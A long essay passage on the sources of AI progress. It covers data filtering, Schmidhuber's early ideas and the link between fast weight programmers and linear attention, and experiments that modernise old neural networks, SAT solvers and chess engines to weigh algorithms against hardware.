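Most of the work on filtering looks incremental. The DataComp-LM team found good examples for its classifier by trying many candidates and checking the benchmark scores. In the Apple study, a very simple classifier produced slightly better training data than classifiers built from language models, even though it was less accurate at its own task. The researchers couldn't explain why. Patel and Han cite a remark by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that automated researchers could find many such improvements just by training models on different data and comparing the results. The general idea of choosing web pages by a signal of quality goes back at least to GPT-2, which used Reddit votes.

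All this trial and error takes compute. The Apple researchers trained more than 500 models to compare their datasets. Synthetic data and distillation also need a capable model, so some of what looks like progress in data comes from earlier, larger training runs. That part could equally count as algorithmic progress, because better algorithms produce better teacher models.

Another part of the gain comes from paying people to produce data, as with the human labels in ImageNet. Millidge put the revenue of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each in 2025, mostly from large AI labs. The labs pay doctors, scientists and other specialists to write questions and worked answers. Millidge compares this to the era of expert systems, when programmers tried to write specialists' knowledge directly into software. Each new set of examples may add only a little, and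 the cost of expert time limits the supply more than a shortage of ideas about neural networks does.

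## Did researchers around 1990 already have the main ideas?

By 1995 researchers had published backpropagation, convolutional networks, rectified units, LSTM, an early form of pretraining and a simplified version of attention. They did not yet have dropout, Adam, batch normalization or softmax attention, which Transformers use to turn relevance scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Many of the published ideas existed only as equations and very small experiments, and nobody knew which would matter.

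### The ideas and their dates

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who worked at the Technical University of Munich around 1990, has compiled much of this history. Most of the early dates below come from his surveys, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) and *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). Both give a lot of space to his own group's work, and he acknowledges in the 2014 survey that his familiarity with that work surely introduced a bias.

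| Component | First known statement | By 1995? | Related step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified unit | 1969, Kunihiko Fukushima | Yes | Common from about 2011 |
| Backpropagation | 1970, Seppo Linnainmaa | Yes | 1986, experiments with hidden layers |
| Convolutional network | 1979, Fukushima | Yes | 1989, training with backpropagation |
| Recurrent network trained by backpropagation | 1986 or earlier | Yes | 1991, analysis of vanishing gradients |
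| Unsupervised pretraining | 1987 proposal, 1991 working system | Yes | 2006, version for non-recurrent networks |
| Adversarial training | 1990, Schmidhuber | In part | 2014, generative adversarial networks |
| Attention without softmax | 1991, Schmidhuber | Yes | 2020, linear Transformers |
| LSTM | 1995, Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber | Yes | 1999–2000, forget gate |
| Dropout | 2012 | No | 1990, random noise in the weights |
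| Adam | 2014 | No | 1993, a separate step size for each weight |
| Softmax attention over a text | 2014 | No | 2017, Transformer |
| Batch normalization | 2015 | No | 2016, layer normalization |

A rectified unit outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Until about 2011 most researchers preferred smooth S-shaped functions, although these flatten out for large inputs and so shrink the gradient. Rectified units take less computation, so a lack of computing power doesn't directly explain why researchers took so long to adopt them. But they help mainly in deep networks, which few people were training.

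The date of backpropagation depends on what counts as inventing it. Control theorists derived the basics in the early 1960s. Linnainmaa described an efficient general version in 1970 without mentioning neural networks, and Paul Werbos applied it to neural networks in 1981. One backward pass takes about as much computation as running the network forward, and it gives the effect of every weight on the loss. Without it, a program would have to change one weight at a time and rerun the network, which takes 10,000 runs for a network with 10,000 weights.

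A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it can recognize a feature anywhere in the image. Fukushima's version, the neocognitron, learned by a local rule that used no labels. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained convolutional layers with backpropagation instead. Schmidhuber points out that the best image networks of 2013 still combined convolution and backpropagation, with some later tricks and much faster chips.

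LSTM was a response to vanishing gradients, which Hochreiter analyzed in his 1991 thesis under Schmidhuber's supervision. In a recurrent network, the training signal shrinks over time steps rather than layers. An LSTM stores its memory c in a way that can avoid this:

c_t = f_t·c_(t−1) + i_t·z_t

Here z is new information, and i controls how much of it enters the memory. In the original design f was always 1, so the signal could pass back through any number of steps without shrinking. The forget gate, which lets the network learn f, came in 1999–2000 and is part of the standard LSTM.

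Most of the methods researchers lacked in 1995 make large networks easier to train or keep them from memorizing their training examples. Some had forerunners that solved part of the problem. Rprop, a 1993 optimizer, gave each weight its own step size, as Adam does, but it worked poorly with the noisy gradients of small batches.

### Schmidhuber's claims about 1990 and 1991

In *Deep Learning* (2019, since updated), Schmidhuber writes that his group published many of the basic ideas of modern AI within 12 months in 1990 and 1991. David Ha, a researcher at Sakana AI, goes further in his preface to *Munich 1991* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2026), writing that "virtually every core building block" of today's language models appeared within a few months of 1991. Three months after *Munich 1991* came out, Sakana AI announced in *The Next Frontier* (2026) that Schmidhuber was joining as chief scientific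 advisor.

Ha's statement is too strong, because Adam, the normalization methods and softmax attention all came more than twenty years later. Schmidhuber's individual claims are better supported, though some of the early methods are much closer to their modern versions than others.

The pretraining system, from April 1991, was a stack of recurrent networks. Each network learned to predict its next input and sent the network above only the inputs it had failed to predict. The higher networks therefore received much shorter sequences, which made it easier to learn a labelled task afterwards. In a 1993 experiment, the method solved a problem that required connecting events 1,200 time steps apart.

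Schmidhuber used next-input prediction to shorten a sequence so that a network could learn a particular task from it. Modern pretraining also trains a network to predict the next input, but the purpose is to give it general knowledge. Schmidhuber's 1991 report also described distillation, which has changed less since then.

Schmidhuber also traces residual connections, the shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer unchanged, to Hochreiter's thesis. Hochreiter's connections had a weight of 1 and carried signals from one time step to the next in a recurrent network. Schmidhuber's group applied the principle to the layers of non-recurrent networks in its Highway Networks of May 2015. ResNet followed seven months later with a simpler version. The mathematical reason for these connections was available in 1991, but nobody used them to build networks with hundreds of layers until 2015.

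The claim about adversarial training depends on a more general argument. In 1990 Schmidhuber described two networks trained toward opposite goals. One produces actions, and the other predicts their effects and learns to reduce its errors. The first is rewarded when those errors are larger, so it learns to choose actions whose effects the second cannot yet predict.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN) in 2014. One network produces images, and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, Schmidhuber (2019) derives the GAN by restricting the 1990 system. In the restricted version, each trial consists of one action, and the first network receives only random noise as input. The environment returns 1 if that network's output belongs to a given set of images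 and 0 if not, and the system sometimes replaces the output with a real image.

The derivation works, but it relies on already knowing the result. The 1990 method was meant for exploring an environment, and somebody still had to see that these restrictions would produce a good image generator. Schmidhuber raised the issue publicly when he interrupted Goodfellow's session at a 2016 conference. According to Analytics India Magazine, other researchers generally sided with Goodfellow.

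### The fast weight programmer

The strongest technical case is a system that Schmidhuber described in March 1991, now known as a fast weight programmer. A slow network learns by gradient descent, and its outputs change the weights of a fast network at every time step. The fast network's weights therefore act as a short-term memory of earlier inputs.

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, gives two ways to compute these changes. The slow network can have one output for each fast weight, but then it needs a very large number of outputs. Alternatively, it can have one output s_a for each unit a where connections start, and one output s_b for each unit b where they end. The change to the weight between them is the product:

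Δw_ab = s_a·s_b

Multiplying every number in one list by every number in another gives a matrix called the outer product. In modern notation, the lists are a key k and a value v, and the query q is the fast network's input. If the changes simply add up, the memory W and the output y at step i are

W_i = W_(i−1) + v_i·k_iᵀ

y_i = W_i·q_i

A Transformer's attention also matches queries with keys, and uses the results to compute a weighted average of the values. Leaving out a scaling constant, that is

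y_i = Σ_j v_j · exp(k_j·q_i) / Σ_m exp(k_m·q_i)

where j and m run over the tokens up to i. The exponential and the division make up the softmax. Without them, each value's weight is just the match between its key and the query, and the sum can be rearranged:

y_i = Σ_j v_j·(k_jᵀ·q_i) = (Σ_j v_j·k_jᵀ)·q_i = W_i·q_i

The two sides differ only in where the brackets go. On the left, the system stores all the keys and values and compares them with the query. On the right, it has already added them into one matrix of fixed size. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) uses this step to show that attention without softmax is equivalent to the 1991 rule. It also extends the result to linear Transformers, a 2020 design that replaces the exponential with a simpler function so that the same rearrangement works.

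The proof needs two small changes to the 1991 system. The first removes the function that Schmidhuber's experiments used to keep the fast weights between 0 and 1, leaving plain addition. The second produces the query through a learned transformation of the input, as in a Transformer, because the 1991 fast network used the input directly.

The 1991 rule also had predecessors. Schlag and colleagues trace memories based on outer products back to 1961, and Christoph von der Malsburg proposed quickly changing connections in 1981. In the earlier outer-product systems, the designer chose which patterns to store, whereas the 1991 slow network learned this by gradient descent, as a Transformer does. Schmidhuber noted at the time that his general weight-update equation was essentially identical to one Möller and Thrun had published in 1990, but that they had not derived an exact way to train such a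 system.

### What the equivalence leaves out

Softmax greatly affects what a model can retrieve. In an invented example, a memory stores the value 3 under the key (1, 0) and the value 5 under the key (0, 1). The query (1, 0) correctly returns 3. If the memory also stores the value 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8), the same query returns 3 + 0.6 × 10 = 9 under the additive rule, because the new key overlaps with the first one.

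Softmax attention can separate the keys if the query is long enough. For the query (10, 0) it returns about 3.1, because the exponential gives nearly all the weight to the best match. The additive rule returns 90, because a longer query only scales up the same mixture.

A key with d numbers allows at most d associations that don't interfere. Schlag and colleagues found that plain addition is a poor rule once a text exceeds this limit, and proposed one that corrects what the memory already holds:

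W_i = W_(i−1) + β_i·(v_i − v̄_i)·k_iᵀ

Here v̄_i is the value the memory currently returns for the key, and β_i, which the model computes, sets how much of the difference to correct. A standard Transformer avoids the problem by storing every key and value separately, but it has to compare every pair of tokens. Schmidhuber argues that in 1991 no journal would have accepted a method that needed so much computation.

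Attention is also only one part of a Transformer. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes the rest. Each attention layer has several heads, which make separate comparisons using different parts of the keys and queries. Ordinary network layers alternate with the attention layers, and each layer has a residual connection and layer normalization. The 1991 experiments used none of these, and neither of their networks had hidden units.

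The Transformer's parallel training relies on a mask in the attention equation. Irie and Gershman show that the mask hides later tokens from earlier ones, so one large matrix calculation can replace a step-by-step process. The purely additive rule can also be computed in parallel. But the function that limited the fast weights in 1991 made each step depend nonlinearly on the previous result, which rules out this shortcut.

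The experiments showed almost nothing about how the idea might work on a larger scale. Klaus Bergner, a student, ran two of them. In the first, the system received a stream of the events A, B and C and had to turn on its output at the first B after each A. With three fast weights, it learned the task within 800 time steps using the product rule, which resembles attention, or within 300 using a separate output for each weight. In the second, it had to remember which of three parking spaces held a car. It learned this within 6,000 steps, but Bergner used only the separate outputs, so the paper's evidence for the product rule comes from the first task alone.

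Schmidhuber presented the method as an alternative to recurrent networks. He suggested it might store information more efficiently than they did, because a network has many more weights than units. By 1993 he was describing learned "internal spotlights of attention". But in his main training algorithm, the computation at each step grew with the number of slow weights times the number of fast ones, so two networks with a million weights each would have required about a trillion updates per step. The paper also describes a second algorithm, which stores past activations and is closer to how researchers train recurrent networks now.

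Even a complete Transformer might have looked unimpressive in 1991. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM was about 8× in small runs and grew with compute. If their fitted trend also holds for smaller runs, the advantage disappears at about 200 times less compute. This rough extrapolation suggests that no experiment at the time could have shown why attention was worth pursuing.

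### Having an idea and making it work

The dispute over credit became especially public when Geoffrey Hinton won the 2019 Honda Prize and Schmidhuber accused the organizers of crediting Hinton with other people's inventions. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports the exchange. Hinton replied that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, that David Rumelhart had reinvented it independently, and that their first publications didn't cite earlier inventors because they didn't know about them. He wrote that his own contribution was to show clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations, which made it popular.

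The two disagree less about the facts than the tone suggests. Schmidhuber's rule is that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it and the popularizer for popularizing it. In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, the psychologist Gary Marcus makes a similar point about Werbos, who he thinks had priority but marketed his work poorly.

But "popularizing" and "marketing" are misleading descriptions of what Hinton says he did. Linnainmaa's algorithm computes a gradient efficiently. Researchers still had to discover, through experiments, that a network trained with this gradient would find useful features in its hidden layers instead of getting stuck.

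LeCun told Analytics India Magazine that Schmidhuber seems to want all the credit to go to whoever had "the germ of an idea". He joked that every theoretical statement in science can be reduced to f(x) = 0 if one is free to choose f and x. LeCun thinks that trying an idea on toy problems isn't enough, and that the hard part is often turning it into something that works.

The joke is a fairer criticism of the claim about GANs than of the claim about attention. A general scheme of two competing networks covers many possible systems, and most of the work is in choosing the right one. The claim about attention concerns a specific equation, the fast weight rule, and linear Transformers use essentially the same equation.

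LeCun's standard also has a weakness, because it favors people who had fast computers. Schmidhuber estimates that computers around 1991 were about a million times slower per dollar than today's. A researcher who had the right method then could not have tested it on real problems, however good their engineering was.

Even experts had difficulty recognizing good ideas. Schmidhuber recounts that LSTM failed its first peer review in 1995, although it later became the standard network for language and speech. The connection between fast weights and attention became clear only after attention had succeeded. Jimmy Ba and colleagues pointed out a relationship in 2016, and Schlag and colleagues gave the full derivation in 2021.

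A list of early ideas that later succeeded also makes choosing the right ones look easier than it was. In 1989 Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who ran a neural network company, counted at least fifty types of network in research or development. Most of them play little part in modern AI. Hinton described one of his own ideas, Boltzmann machines, to a University of Edinburgh interviewer as "a great idea that never worked that well". Anyone trying to build modern AI in 1990 would have had to pick a handful of these ideas and combine them, without the later results that show which ones work.

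### What researchers said they lacked

Hecht-Nielsen's count comes from a February 1989 article by Naomi Freundlich, which Popular Science reprinted in *From the archives*. Freundlich attributed the revival of neural networks to cheap memory, faster computers and better learning rules, above all backpropagation. Tom Schwartz, a consultant, told her that Frank Rosenblatt had proposed networks with several layers around 1960 but had no good rule for training them. In his view, researchers had found this missing idea by 1989.

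The article's main example is NetTalk, which learned to pronounce English words. It had 300 units and more than 10,000 connections. After training on 1,000 words, it took up to a week to build a 20,000-word dictionary. Most researchers simulated their networks on ordinary computers. Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon University said building a chip for one network could take two or three years, so it made sense to find the best architecture in simulation first.

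The size of neural networks was an obvious concern. DARPA, the US military research agency, had studied the field and judged existing networks to be far less complex than an insect's nervous system. It projected that they might approach a bee's within five years, and recommended spending $400 million on the field over eight years.

Researchers were also unsure how to design the networks. John Hopfield, whose 1982 paper had helped revive the field, doubted that information should flow only from input to output, because the brain contains a lot of feedback. Fahlman complained that neurobiologists could not explain exactly what happens in a synapse, the connection between two nerve cells. Both looked to the brain for guidance, but most later progress did not rely on it.

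According to Schmidhuber, researchers had found by the late 1980s that deep networks were hard to train, and by the early 1990s this difficulty was a research topic. So the people who worked on these networks knew that they lacked a method as well as computing power. Bill Gourgey, in his modern introduction, calls data the missing ingredient of 1989, but nobody quoted in Freundlich's article complained about a shortage of it.

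## What happens when old programs are rebuilt with new methods or run on new machines?

The historical record shows which ideas researchers had by the early 1990s, but not how well those ideas would have worked with later techniques or faster computers. Researchers can test this more directly by rebuilding an old neural network and replacing its parts with modern ones, or by training it with far more computation. In other areas of computing, researchers have run old and new programs on both old and new machines.

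### LeCun's 1989 digit reader

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images, each 16 by 16 pixels. Training took 23 passes through the images and three days on a Sun workstation. The network misclassified 5% of the test images.

Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network in 2022 and trained it in 90 seconds on a laptop, about 3,000 times faster than the original. The original images seem to be lost, so he took the same number of digits from MNIST, a larger, later collection, and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels. He guessed some details missing from the paper, such as the pattern of connections between two of the layers, and replaced its special optimizer with plain SGD. His copy made 82 errors on 2,007 test images, or about 4%, which is close to the original result.

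He then modernized the network step by step. The last column gives each step's share of the fall from 82 errors to 32, on a logarithmic scale:

| Change | Training passes | Test errors | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 23 | 82 | |
| Modern loss function | 23 | 87 | −6% |
| AdamW in place of SGD | 23 | 72 | 20% |
| Randomly shifted images | 60 | 43 | 55% |
| Dropout and rectified units | 80 | 32 | 31% |

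The new loss function cut the errors on the training images from 45 to zero but slightly raised the errors on the test images, so the network was memorizing its examples. Most of the later improvement came from preventing this. Karpathy shifted each training image by up to one pixel to give the network more varied examples, and then added dropout. Rectified units and extra training passes did not help much when he added each to the original network on its own.

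None of this required a faster computer. Karpathy estimates that the final version would have taken almost 12 days to train on the 1989 workstation, so a researcher at the time who knew what to change could have removed about 60% of the errors. Shifting an image by a pixel is also a very simple idea, but researchers did not know that these particular changes would help.

Slow computers made that knowledge harder to get, though. At three days per run, one workstation could complete about 120 runs a year, which Karpathy's laptop could do in three hours. So hardware can hold back the discovery of a method even when it is fast enough to run the method.

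More data also helped. When Karpathy kept the 1989 methods but trained on 50,000 images, about seven times as many, the errors fell from 82 to 54. Adding the modern methods reduced them to 24.

The gains from modern methods and extra data overlap. The methods alone cut the errors by a factor of 2.56 and the data alone by 1.52, which would multiply to 3.9, but together they cut the errors by a factor of only 3.4. This is probably because shifted images and dropout reduce memorization, and so do more real images. On a log scale, the methods account for 66–77% of the combined reduction and the data for 23–34%, depending on which change comes first.

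These rough shares describe a reduction in errors, not a saving in compute. With only 2,007 test images, a difference of five or ten errors could be chance. Karpathy also had no separate set of images for choosing between versions, so he may have used the test errors he reported to make those choices. Part of the gain that the table lists under methods also required about three and a half times as many training passes.

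After these changes he ran out of easy improvements. A tiny Transformer for images did worse than the convolutional network. He thought further progress would require a larger network, and therefore a faster computer. Residual connections and normalization, two of the most important later methods, mainly help networks far larger than this one, so the experiment can't measure their value.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy said more generally that data, hardware, software and algorithms all had to improve together, and that their contributions were "surprisingly equal". The 1989 rebuild doesn't really support the claim of equal contributions, since methods brought at least two-thirds of the reduction in errors. In the interview he said he needed dropout and longer training in addition to better algorithms, while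 in the experiment they were part of the modern methods. Contributions may still have been roughly equal across the field over several decades, but an experiment on one small network can't establish that.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, objects to the first claim, arguing that developers can usually work around a weakness in one factor by putting more into the others. As a test, he suggests keeping GPT-3's architecture, optimizer or loss function and applying modern techniques and budgets to everything else. Karpathy's results partly support this objection, because better methods and more data each helped without the other. But some methods are much harder to do without.

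### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

A 2010 experiment did roughly the opposite of Karpathy's, keeping an old training method and greatly increasing the compute. By then the best programs for reading MNIST digits had become complicated. One trained the layers of a convolutional network one at a time without labels, then trained the whole network with labels, and misread 0.39% of the test images.

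In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether these complications were necessary. They used networks with no convolution and trained them by ordinary backpropagation, one image at a time and without momentum. The learning rate shrank after each pass, but otherwise the method was decades old. Their smallest network had 1.3 million weights and an error rate of 0.49%. The best had five hidden layers and 12 million weights, and misread 35 of the 10,000 test images (0.35%).

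The best network trained for 114.5 hours on a graphics card, which ran backpropagation about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. On the ordinary processor, training would have taken around six months. In the late 1990s, when researchers first tried such networks on MNIST, processors were at least 20 times slower than that, so the same run would have taken about ten years. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

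However, their result also depended on a newer technique. Before each pass, a program slightly rotated, stretched or slanted every training image and added wavy distortions that imitate small hand movements. The network was therefore rarely trained on exactly the same image twice, and the team says this is why its 12 million weights didn't simply memorize the 60,000 digits. The wavy distortions came from a 2003 paper, which used them to train a convolutional network that reached an error rate of 0.40%. The method also drew on knowledge of handwriting. For example, the program rotated 1s and 7s less than other digits because the two look alike.

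The team didn't report what happened without the deformed images, so their experiment can't separate the value of the deformations from that of the graphics card. Each probably depended on the other. A large network would have memorized a fixed set of images, and an endless supply of new ones is of little use if the computer is too slow to train on them. In Karpathy's experiment, altering the training images was the most valuable single change.

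The margin was also only four errors, 35 against the previous best program's 39, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that a plain network matched the complicated ones. That is still important, because many researchers believed that backpropagation alone couldn't train deep networks of this kind. One of the team's networks had nine hidden layers and an error rate of 0.44%.

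### A language model from 2003 with modern parts

Reading digits is easy by modern standards. For language, making the model larger helped much less without new methods. *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models* (Sun and Iyyer, 2021) rebuilt a language model that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in 2003. The model represents each of the last few words as a list of numbers, joins the lists end to end, and passes them through one layer to predict the next word. Hardware limited the original to a window of five words.

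Sun and Iyyer first enlarged the model without changing its design. Then they built a modern version with more layers, a window of 15 words and a learned summary of the earlier text. They also added residual connections, layer normalization, dropout, rectified units and the Adam optimizer. These are the perplexities on WikiText-103, the set of Wikipedia articles (lower is better):

| Model | Weights | Perplexity |
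|---|---|---|
| 2003 design | 32 million | 216.0 |
| 2003 design, enlarged | 221 million | 128.2 |
| Modern version, 1 layer | 123 million | 52.8 |
| Modern version, 4 layers | 128 million | 38.3 |
| Modern version, 16 layers | 148 million | 31.7 |
| Transformer | 148 million | 25.0 |

Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the improvement from the 2003 design to the Transformer can be split as before. Enlarging the old design accounts for 24% of the fall in loss, the modern parts and extra layers for 65%, and the remaining step to the Transformer for 11%. The shares would differ if measured in compute, because each further reduction in loss usually takes more compute than the last. The final 11% could therefore be equivalent to a large increase in compute.

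The size of that last step also depends on the text. The modernized 2003 model beat the Transformer when they had fewer than about 20 preceding words. With more words, the modernized model stopped improving while the Transformer kept getting better. Sun and Iyyer also used a test in which the final word of a passage can be guessed only from its wider context. The Transformer got more than 30% of these words right and the modernized model less than 1%. On ordinary passages the gap was small, at 36% against 30%. Average perplexity hides this difference because most words are fairly predictable from the few before them.

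Sun and Iyyer then removed one modern part at a time from the 16-layer model:

| Part removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 31.7 |
| Layer normalization | 33.0 |
| Summary of earlier text | 41.9 |
| Adam (replaced by SGD) | 418.5 |
| Residual connections | 660.0 |

Without either residual connections or Adam, the modern version did much worse than the small 2003 original. On a logarithmic scale, removing residual connections undid 158% of the improvement from 216 to 31.7, and replacing Adam undid 134%. These shares add up to almost 300%, so it makes no sense to divide credit between the parts. The extra layers and the methods for training them depend on each other, because a 16-layer network is useless without a way to train all its layers.

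Economists call two things complements when each is worth more with the other present. In Karpathy's experiment, modern methods and extra data were partly substitutes, because each provided some of the same improvement. When two changes are complements, removing either one destroys the gain from both, so ablating each in turn makes each appear responsible for the whole gain. Adding only one of them to an old system may produce no gain.

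The figure for SGD may overstate Adam's importance, because with careful tuning and small batches, SGD performed nearly as well as Adam in experiments by Srećković and colleagues.

In 2003, faster hardware alone could not have turned Bengio's design into the 31.7 model, because most of the modern parts did not exist yet. These parts are general tools rather than ideas about language. But the modern version also needed modern hardware. It trained for 32 hours on four graphics cards, and would not have fit in their memory without two further tricks for handling a large vocabulary.

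Sun and Iyyer improved the Transformer by replacing its first attention layer with the 2003 method of joining neighboring words, which lowered its perplexity from 25.0 to 24.1.

### Old and new solvers on old and new machines

None of these three experiments used an old computer. A complete comparison would run both the old and new programs on both the old and new machines. Researchers have tested all four combinations for the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and must find values that make the formula true or show that none exist.

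In the early 1990s most solvers of this kind used DPLL. It guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and, if it reaches a contradiction, goes back to try another value. In the late 1990s researchers developed conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). After a contradiction, a CDCL solver identifies which guesses caused it and adds a new rule to the formula, so it never repeats that combination.

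Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three solvers from 2003 and three from 2016–2019 on a 1999 Pentium III and a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem and the same small amount of memory on both machines. In an updated version from 2021, these are the average numbers of problems solved, out of 200:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
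| 2003 solvers | 41 | 91 |
| 2016–2019 solvers | 92 | 186 |

New software and new hardware each more than doubled the number of problems solved, with almost equal effects. Together they raised it 4.5-fold, slightly less than the 4.9-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate effects. By this measure, their effects look nearly independent, although the limit of 200 problems may have reduced the measured benefit of combining them.

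All six solvers already used CDCL, however, so the table shows only the refinements made after that breakthrough. To measure the breakthrough itself, Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had programmed methods from several periods in the same plain style, without special tricks for particular hardware:

| Knuth's solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
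|---|---|---|
| DPLL | 6 | 6 |
| DPLL with look-ahead | 16 | 19 |
| CDCL | 30 | 98 |

Twenty years of hardware progress more than tripled the number of problems that the CDCL solver could handle, but did not increase the number for the basic DPLL solver. CDCL's advantage over basic DPLL therefore grew from 5× on the old machine to 16× on the new one. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with compute. In both cases the new idea helped more on faster machines, so there is no single way to divide the gain between ideas and hardware.

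The comparison depends quite a lot on which programs are chosen. In the 2020 version of the study, Fichte and colleagues used two other old solvers, Grasp and zChaff, in place of two of the 2003 solvers. Grasp solved 73 problems on the old machine and only 76 on the new one, which would suggest that hardware hardly mattered. The team later dropped Grasp because a bug made its behavior unpredictable, and zChaff because it gave wrong answers. In the 2020 version, new software on the old machine beat old software on the new machine by 94 to 80 on average. In the updated version, the lead was 92 to 91. Counting every problem that at least one solver in a group could solve, the old software on the new machine comes out ahead by 134 to 124.

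New programs can also perform poorly on old machines. MapleSat19 won a major competition in 2019 but solved only 72 problems on the 1999 computer, while Glucose, which is three years older, solved 105. The team had no firm explanation but suspected that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it to modern hardware.

In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) ran competition-winning solvers from 1992 to 2022 on the same 2016 hardware. Solvers improved slowly in most years, with larger jumps every three to five years. One jump came around 2005, when developers began simplifying each formula before the search started. This pattern suggests that the software gains came from both gradual refinement and several larger advances. However, new solvers often build directly on the previous winner, so it is hard to tell how much of a jump to credit to earlier work.

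Biere and colleagues point out that they all have a stake in the SAT competitions, as entrants or organizers. Developers also tune new solvers on problems from past competitions, which can make them look better than they are. The team therefore used six sets of problems from two decades, and newer solvers did better on all six, including the set from 2002.

### Chess on a 1994 home computer

Chess programs have an even longer record, and their strength is easy to measure with Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimated how slow a computer could be and still play at that level with later software. Hippke limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, could examine in each game, and used old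 speed tests to match each limit to a type of computer.

Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 when run at the speed of a 486, a home computer processor in 1994. With the right software, a cheap computer could apparently have beaten Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke found that better software was equivalent to at most 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

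The advantage shrank on even slower machines, because a very slow computer can't examine enough positions for any program to play well. Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on old hardware, even though neural programs can beat traditional ones on modern machines. The experiment didn't use a real 486. It also kept memory constant, which Hippke admits may be unrealistic for very old machines.

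A test like this shows only part of the progress in software. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) distinguishes three sources of improvement: better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers. Separating them takes two measurements: how little compute a new program needs to beat an old one running on its original machine, and how much compute the old program needs to beat the new one running on a modern machine.

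Christiano illustrates the difference with invented numbers. The new program might win with 1% of the old machine's compute, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new machine's compute. The new software would then be 100 times more efficient at the old level of play and 10,000 times more efficient at the new level. The extra factor of 100 would come from adapting to bigger computers. As with a compute-equivalent gain that changes with scale, an average over both situations would be too high for one and too low for the other.

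The second match is hard to arrange. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, searched a large public list of chess program ratings and found no case of an old program running on a modern machine.

Modern programs may also depend on modern computing power even when they run on old machines. Christiano notes that developers have used large computers to play huge numbers of games and to solve endgames completely, and that a program can use the results on a slow machine. A researcher in 1994 could have run such a program but not produced it. The same is true of distilled language models. Counting all of these programs' gains as human insight would exaggerate what research alone achieved.

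In a reply to Christiano, Hippke guessed that software had brought about 70% of the improvement in chess over 25 years. In the supporting calculation, eight years of work on Stockfish added 700 rating points and faster hardware added 375. But the calculation's other figures, a 400-fold increase in compute and 70 points per doubling, imply that hardware added about 600 points, which would reduce software's share to 54%. Another participant said that matches between versions of the same program overstate its progress, which would reduce software's share further.

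### Hindsight in choosing what to test

The broadest of these comparisons, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), examined SAT solvers, chess and Go, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, mixed integer programming (a type of optimization problem), and machine learning. In many of these areas, the gains from better algorithms were 50–100% as large as those from hardware, which means algorithms brought between a third and a half of the total. Improvements tended to be incremental and formed fairly smooth curves over time.

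Such comparisons support the view that progress comes from accumulation, but the result depends heavily on which problems are chosen. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), which summarizes Grace's findings, puts low confidence in the estimate and notes that some of the examples attracted attention because they had improved so much. Some algorithms for mixed integer programming doubled in speed every year on the same hardware, which compounds to about 1,000× in a decade. Performance in recent SAT competitions improved by 5–15% a year, which compounds to between 1.6× and 4× over the same period. Surveys that chose SAT problems after the fact showed much faster progress than the competitions did.

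The choice of which problems to study can also hide breakthroughs. A commenter on Christiano's post argues that problems with long, consistent records are the ones nobody has suddenly solved. Chess fits that description for most of its history, but the commenter says that on some other problems a single paper has cut the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude. If the commenter is right, Grace's curves are smooth partly because only some fields had enough data to draw a curve. The curves also average over many separate tasks. AI Impacts notes that progress in the SAT competitions came from widely varying improvements on particular problems, so a large advance on one type of problem may look like a small step in the total.

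The neural network experiments have a similar weakness. LeCun's digit reader and Bengio's language model led directly to later successes, which is why people thought of rebuilding them. A fairer test of what researchers had in 1989 would be to pick at random some of the fifty or more types of network that Hecht-Nielsen counted that year, and give each one the same modern parts, data and tuning. If most of them did well, the choice of architecture would matter less than the later methods and machines, but LeCun's choice would deserve more of the credit if only the convolutional network did well.

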